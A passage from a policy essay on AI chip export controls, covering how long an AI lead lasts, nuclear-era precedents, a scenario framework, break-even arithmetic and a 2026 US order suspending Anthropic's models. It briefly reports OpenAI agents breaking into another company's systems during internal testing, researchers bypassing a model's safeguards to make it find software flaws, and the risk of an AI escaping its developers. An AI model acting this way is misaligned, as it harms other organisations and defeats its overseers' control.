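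In every row, the follower reaches the leader's present level after the same number of months. The gap in months grows only if the leader does research faster, for instance because it has more chips. No software can keep doubling every month for long, and once progress slows, a follower that is six months behind soon has nearly the same abilities. A leader that wants a permanent advantage therefore has to use its lead while progress is fast.

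Nobody has observed the pace of progress at the threshold. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, which matches the middle row, but people were still directing the research. A government that plans for the bottom row relies on the most uncertain part of the growth models. Planning for the top row assumes that automating research would slow progress.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

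Even a country with a 64-fold advantage in research would have to build things. In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, James Fearon gives the example of an AI that works out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well. Somebody then has to build factories and settle thousands of production details, and an army has to train with the drones and change how it fights. If this takes two years and the rival's AI is six months behind, the rival can field its own swarms only about six months after the leader does.

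A short lead matters more in cyberattack, because a model can use a newly discovered flaw the same day, without a factory. But Fearon expects damage to a nuclear command system to be temporary in most cases, so an attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

Destroying the weapons is hard because the attack has to work the first time and nobody can rehearse it at full scale. Suppose an attacker has to destroy 100 launchers and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and a single surviving launcher could destroy a city. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all of them, the attacker needs a 99.99 per cent chance with each.

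The defender can also make its nuclear weapons harder to disable. It can add decoys, move launchers at random and disconnect launch controls from outside networks. If AI makes submarines easy to find at sea, it can put its missile submarines in large inland lakes. A near-perfect missile shield would encourage rivals to smuggle bombs in instead. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny next to America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade.

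This is the best objection to the idea of a decisive advantage over China, but countermeasures take time too, and Fearon admits that a defender does better if it has time to adapt. If capability doubled monthly, the leader could find weaknesses faster than the defender could build submarines or decoys.

The argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and most have none. Taiwan is the most important case. Fearon notes that if China got better targeting AI first, it could use it to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. A lead could therefore decide a war without giving any country control of the world. Segal adds that if AI begins to improve itself and still needs enormous amounts of compute, middle powers such as India and Japan may never catch up, so a lead over them could last even if a lead over China does not.

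### Rivals that act before the leader does

The leader's rivals may not wait to find out whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what political leaders believe AI can do. A government may attack to stop its nuclear weapons becoming useless, even if they were never at risk. It could use sabotage, cyberattack or assassination, and the victim might struggle to prove who was responsible.

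Secrecy makes this worse because rivals have to guess how far ahead the leader is, although keeping its best models internal also makes the leader harder to copy. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps sees this period of uncertainty as the main danger and thinks a faster but more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees because he expects speed itself to cause accidents and conflict. On either view, a leader that completely hides its progress can't also reassure its rivals about it.

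### The American nuclear monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted 49 months, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. The Central Intelligence Agency had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had given Moscow the American design, and the first Soviet bomb largely copied it. The next American lead was shorter. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one three years later.

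The American monopoly on nuclear weapons brought much less power than the argument for a decisive advantage suggests. While it lasted, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. One reason was that the United States had few bombs. According to official figures released decades later, it had 13 in 1947 and 170 in 1949. A few people in the West called for a preventive war, but the American government never adopted the idea.

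For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, yet it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. China today is better protected than the Soviet Union was then, because it already has nuclear weapons. Both points suggest that a six-month lead in AI would not bring domination.

An AI lead could grow faster than the American nuclear lead did but also end more suddenly, so it could be either more or less valuable. Atomic bombs did not help anyone design better bombs, so four years of monopoly did not speed up American research in the way that automated AI research might. Soviet engineers who had the plans still needed uranium, reactors and several years of work, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run them immediately on chips they already have.

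Everyone knew in 1945 which country had the atomic bomb, but if American and Chinese companies both keep their best AI models internal, neither government will know exactly how large the lead is, or even be certain which country has it.

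## How to decide before the evidence is in

A government has to set chip policy without knowing when automated AI research will arrive, how much controls will add to the country's lead or how long that lead will last. It can choose the policy that best fits the answers it finds most likely, or one that would do reasonably well under several. Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman recommend the second approach in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), which is mostly a method for choosing while experts still disagree. Their case for strict controls depends on forecasts, and Brookings turned it into an argument for looser controls.

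### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions and allow two answers to each:

- Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time with AI that excels at some work, such as coding, and struggles with the rest? They call the second kind of AI "bounded and jagged".
- Will rivals find breakthroughs hard to copy, or easy?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or does it concentrate on using AI and imitating later?

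The answers combine into eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman directly discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing, so the other four entries in the last column are inferences from their broader advice.

| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Chip policy it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Tighten every layer of the supply chain as far as officials can enforce |
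| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect compute and model weights, and share access selectively with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Use controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block others or to build defences |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, without hindering sales to other countries |
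| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Share infrastructure with partners and keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Expect little from controls, which may even backfire |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the default abroad |

Only World 1 calls for the strictest possible controls. Suppose a government gives superintelligence a 50 per cent chance, thinks breakthroughs are 40 per cent likely to be hard to copy, and sees a 50 per cent chance that China is racing. If these three are independent, the probability of World 1 is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. But Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence first, China would probably start racing overnight. If superintelligence always sets off a Chinese race, the probability doubles to 20 per cent. Signs that China is not racing today are therefore weak grounds for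 relaxing, because nobody has superintelligence yet.

The value of chip controls also depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman consider controls essentially useless if China can catch up because it has a good alternative to American chips. If it catches up through distillation or theft, controls can still slow it down. China is now closer to the second case, since most of its compute comes from American-designed chips.

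To use the framework, a government picks the world it thinks most likely and checks that each policy makes sense there. It then looks for ways to limit the damage in the worst worlds, including unlikely ones, and asks which policies it could reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch for new evidence on all three questions, such as a change in how quickly Chinese companies reproduce a new ability, and update the odds of each world.

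By this test, a ban on selling advanced chips to China is valuable in some worlds and harmful in others. Defences against cyberattack do well in all of them, because they work against both criminals and rival states. A larger power supply and more skilled researchers also do well in every world, because they add to American capacity without taking anything from China. Limits on chipmaking machines do fairly well because they delay the Chinese chips that would make other controls useless, although they are less useful if AI progress levels off and anyone can copy the technology. Protecting model weights is more useful in some worlds than in others. Sullivan and Feldman think that in World 7 secrecy would bring little benefit, and that openly releasing safe versions of American models might work better.

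Chatham House also recommends limiting the compute available for training powerful AI, on top of the restrictions on chips, because it expects rivals to get around any single control eventually.

### A break-even rule

A count of worlds cannot determine whether a policy is worth its price, because some worlds are likelier than others and some have more at stake. A simple rule takes account of both. Controls pay for themselves if

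*p* × *q* × *B* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that AI reaches the threshold while the policy is in force, *q* is the chance that controls then change the outcome, *B* is the loss they would avoid and *C* is their cost. These letters have different meanings from those in the RAND game. This *p* is narrower than the one in the chain of claims, which covered everything that had to be true. Rearranging gives the break-even probability, *p* = *C* / (*q* × *B*).

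The figures here are invented. Let *C* be $90 billion over five years and *B* $5 trillion. If *q* is 10 per cent, controls are worthwhile when *p* is above 18 per cent. If *q* is 2 per cent, *p* has to be above 90 per cent.

| Chance that controls change the outcome | Break-even *p* if the loss is $1 trillion | If it is $5 trillion | If it is $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 90 per cent | 18 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
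| 5 per cent | Never pays | 36 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 2 per cent | Never pays | 90 per cent | 22.5 per cent |

Public argument is mostly about *p*, but the other numbers now matter more for automated AI research, because on present evidence it will more likely than not arrive within five years. With *p* at 60 per cent and $5 trillion at stake, controls are worth their cost if *q* is above 3 per cent. Two officials who agree about the date can still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks an extra month or two of lead could decide who dominates and the other thinks it would change very little.

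A single value of *q* also hides the time that controls take to work. Suppose they do little in the first year, most in the next three, and less in the fifth as Chinese factories catch up:

| When AI reaches the threshold | Probability | Chance that controls change the outcome | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 20 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| Second to fourth year | 40 per cent | 6 per cent | 2.4 per cent |
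| Fifth year | 10 per cent | 3 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The products add up to 2.9 per cent. For a loss of $5 trillion, that is worth $145 billion, so the controls are worth their cost. More than four-fifths of the benefit comes from the middle years, so news that the threshold is only months away weakens the case for a new sales ban.

The rule's most serious omission is the risk that controls provoke a conflict. If controls raise the chance of war by *r* and that war would cost *D*, the government has to add *r* × *D* to *C*. If *D* is $10 trillion, half a percentage point of extra risk adds $50 billion, and with *q* at 10 per cent the break-even *p* rises from 18 to 28 per cent. Five percentage points add $500 billion, and controls then cost more than they are worth at any *p*. Nobody can estimate *r* that precisely, or even be sure that it is positive. Controls may make China more likely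 to move against Taiwan, or less likely by denying China the targeting systems that would make an attack attractive.

Some benefits of controls, such as time to patch software, don't depend on AI reaching a threshold, and a government should subtract these from *C*. It should also compare controls with the next best use of the same effort. If blocking distillation would add more to the lead for less money, a chip ban can be the wrong priority even if it passes the break-even test.

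Putting a dollar value on *B* is questionable when the feared loss is permanent dictatorship or human extinction. Someone who treats that loss as unlimited will conclude that controls are worthwhile at any *p* above zero. But an AI that escapes its developers could cause the same loss, so this person must also treat the dangers of racing as unlimited, and can no longer use the rule to weigh one danger against the other.

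### Waiting and changing course

The rule treats the choice as one a government makes once. In practice it can also wait for better evidence, or act now and change its mind. Take the first example again, with *q* at 10 per cent and a cost of $18 billion a year for five years. Suppose that after one year everyone will know whether the threshold is near. Waiting has a price, because China keeps buying chips in the meantime, so let *q* fall to 6 per cent for a government that delays. If *p* is the chance that the threshold is near, the expected gains are:

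| Choice | Expected gain in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Act now and keep the controls for five years | 500*p* − 90 |
| Act now and withdraw after a year if the threshold is far off | 428*p* − 18 |
| Wait a year and act only if the threshold is near | 228*p* |

The second line comes from a gain of 410 if the threshold is near and a loss of 18 if it is not. The third is the $300 billion that later controls would be worth, minus four years' cost.

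If the government cannot withdraw the controls, acting now is better than waiting only when *p* is above 33 per cent. If it can, the threshold falls to 9 per cent, so officials need much less evidence to justify a control they can actually undo. But waiting a year may not settle the question, since a self-sustaining acceleration looks much like a temporary one at first. In that case, a government that waited will have learned little, and its controls will be less effective.

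Real controls and real sales both fall between the first two lines of the table. The United States can stop selling chips in a day, but it cannot recall those it has sold. Mint reports that a large number of H200s are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong. Beijing could gradually let them into the mainland to ease the current shortage.

Lifting a ban may not bring customers back either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe still built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its system and China built one, and the three together cost tens of billions of dollars.

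Selling chips to China and banning their sale can cause losses that last for different lengths of time. Suppose Washington lets China buy enough chips to enlarge its stock by 10 per cent, and the stock would otherwise double every year. After three years those chips make up about 1 per cent of the total, and after five many will be out of use. But a competitor that grew because a ban kept American chips out can last for decades. Selling is therefore the harder mistake to repair if advanced AI is two years away, while banning is if it is fifteen years away. An appeal to "keep our options open" can support either policy, depending on which date is assumed.

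### A missile gap and a late ban

The United States has acted on a mistaken estimate of a rival's technology before. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. Later evidence suggests that only four were operational.

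The early estimates described how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if the leadership made them its priority, which it had not done. The highest figures usually came from the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. Forecasts about AI can go wrong in the same two ways. They can confuse what China could do with more chips with what it plans to do, and many of the best-informed forecasters work for companies that would profit if their forecasts were believed.

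Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded within weeks of taking office that the Soviet Union had no lead, but the administration kept expanding the American force, which eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Many historians think American superiority was one reason Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba in 1962, which brought the two countries close to nuclear war. The error about *p* had therefore led to a large *C* and a dangerous *r*.

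Britain's response to Pakistan's nuclear programme is an example of acting too late. The metallurgist A. Q. Khan returned to Pakistan from the Netherlands in 1975 with designs for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The programme needed electrical devices called inverters to control the centrifuges' speed. In 1978 it bought some from a British factory, supposedly for a textile mill, and Britain's export rules did not cover them. Britain restricted inverters later that year, after an MP asked about the sale in Parliament. By then Pakistan had its first batch, and it began buying parts to build its own. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

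The purchase that justified the ban was the one the ban needed to stop. Chip sales pose a similar problem, because the clearest evidence that a Chinese company has enough compute to automate AI research would be that it has done so. But satellites ended the argument over the missile gap by letting Washington count launchers, and a government unsure about AI can likewise pay for better measurements before it needs them.

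### Rules that respond to evidence

Policymakers could use such measurements to set capability triggers, which are test results or events, specified in advance, that automatically change a rule. Amodei's proposal to stop training when a model becomes too capable for its safeguards is a domestic example. A trigger for chip policy might end all Chinese rentals of computing power once independent evaluators find that AI has tripled the pace of AI research.

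False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the threshold is within two years, and a test comes back positive 80 per cent of the time if it is and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. The chance of a true alarm is then 8 per cent and the chance of a false one is 9 per cent, so a positive result is right less than half the time. If the government requires two independent tests to be positive, the result is right about 88 per cent of the time, but more than a third of real cases are missed. One positive test is enough to suspend new rentals, because officials can resume them later. Steps that are hard to reverse need a second. Controls on chipmaking machines take effect too slowly for the government to wait for either test.

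Triggers can also loosen rules. Washington has no definition of a sufficient lead, and a trigger for loosening would provide one. Qian notes that people in Washington keep describing China as catching up, although Chinese models have consistently been behind in evaluations over the past year. A government could, for example, commit in advance to relaxing some controls once CAISI has measured a lead of more than 12 months twice in a row. Officials could still break that commitment, but they would have to explain why.

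A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless somebody renews it, so it requires no measurement. It makes officials defend a control that they might otherwise leave in place out of habit. If Chinese companies believed that a ban would lapse, they would also have less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. They might not believe it, though, because when the main US export control law lapsed in August 2001, presidents kept its rules in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. A fixed date also doesn't depend on events, so a control could expire just as automated research begins.

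Licences are the most flexible instrument, since officials can grant fewer of them without writing a new rule. The November rule on remote access works this way. According to ChinaTalk, BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year and has not stated what factors it will weigh. With so few applications, officials could attach conditions to each licence, such as audits or a right to cut off the customer. But without stated factors, a trade bargain or a company's lobbying may sway a decision as easily as new evidence about AI. Published criteria would limit such influence and still let officials tighten access.

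All three designs work better if the government knows what is happening inside AI companies, but at present it relies largely on the companies' goodwill to find out. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a framework for early federal access to models that are about to be released, but Compliance Week describes the framework as voluntary. Woodward and Rogoyski criticise the focus on release because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems in July were running in an internal test. Automated AI research would also happen inside companies.

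A reporting law could require companies to disclose how much of their research compute AI agents use, how long each new generation of models takes, and how much of the work people still check. METR has already seen some evidence of this kind at Anthropic. Commercial worries kept much of it from the public, but confidential reports to the government would largely avoid them. California made a start in 2025 with a law that requires large developers to give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

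Mandatory reporting would be useful in all of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds, and it would cost much less than a chip ban. But it would cover only American companies, not Chinese ones. Companies might report whatever makes them look important or harmless, as they can with lines of code, so evaluators would need to check the figures on site. A leak could also alarm the Chinese government at the worst time.

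### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the US government responded to evidence very quickly, without any published trigger. Three days after Anthropic released its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to them. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for Lawfare, call this the first use of American export controls on an AI model rather than on chips.

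Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws, and officials feared that hostile users could do the same. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company later tested weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension withheld an ability that foreigners could get elsewhere.

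On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter against the Amazon technique. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the lack of a federal AI law, which leaves the government to improvise with export controls. Tech Policy Press describes the result as a de facto licensing regime, in which officials decide who may use which model.

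The order was formally easy to reverse, but foreign customers now know that another can follow. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. *Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's AI and digital council, calls the episode a wake-up call for Europe. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, says that European and Asian customers are looking for "less erratic sources", and that Chinese open-weight models attract them partly because no government can suddenly ban their use.

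### Whether other countries should buy compute now

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the compute behind frontier AI, so nearly every other country has to work out how to protect itself against a decision made in Washington or Beijing. One option is to buy chips before access closes. The November rule has already narrowed access for some countries, such as Indonesia and Brazil.

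When the model disappeared in June, chips alone would not have replaced it. A country would also need to train its own model or have another one ready to run. Woodward and Rogoyski think only a handful of states can train frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, and the cost of competing keeps growing. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts.

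Running somebody else's model is far cheaper. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for its open-weight Kimi K3. At the cluster's price of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million, and a hundred such groups would cost $190 million to $320 million. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise estimate that a government could serve its own departments and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would add less than $10 million. The fallback would be weaker than the best American models, especially at finding software flaws, but adequate for much routine work, including a good deal of cyber defence.

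A country that buys an AI system early pays more, because the same ability gets cheaper over time. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance roughly every eight months. If running a model became cheaper at the same rate, a system that costs $100 million today would cost about $35 million in a year, so waiting would save about $65 million. If losing access without a fallback would cost the country $500 million, buying now would be worthwhile when the chance of losing access within the year is above 13 per cent. If prices fall more slowly, a smaller chance is enough. A country can also split the purchase, buying enough now for hospitals, power grids and government, and the rest later.

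A country that builds a national data centre with American chips and software exchanges one dependence for another. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite involve a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates got closer to the frontier than most countries by spending about $148 billion since early 2024, but it had to accept American export conditions and limits on working with China.

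Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, with an open-weight model as a third option, and to practise switching between them. They would also keep the model's weights on domestic servers. A downloaded model, like a delivered chip, stays where it is even if a government later cuts off supply. Washington has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones.

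No purchase can guarantee Britain continued access to the best American models, so Woodward and Rogoyski consider its remaining exposure mainly diplomatic. They want dependent countries to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, much as they do for energy and weapons supplies. They accept that the June order may be a one-off, but expect governments to reuse a measure once they have shown that it works. Washington has a reason to offer such terms, because American AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and every customer who hedges with a Chinese model makes another sudden order more costly.
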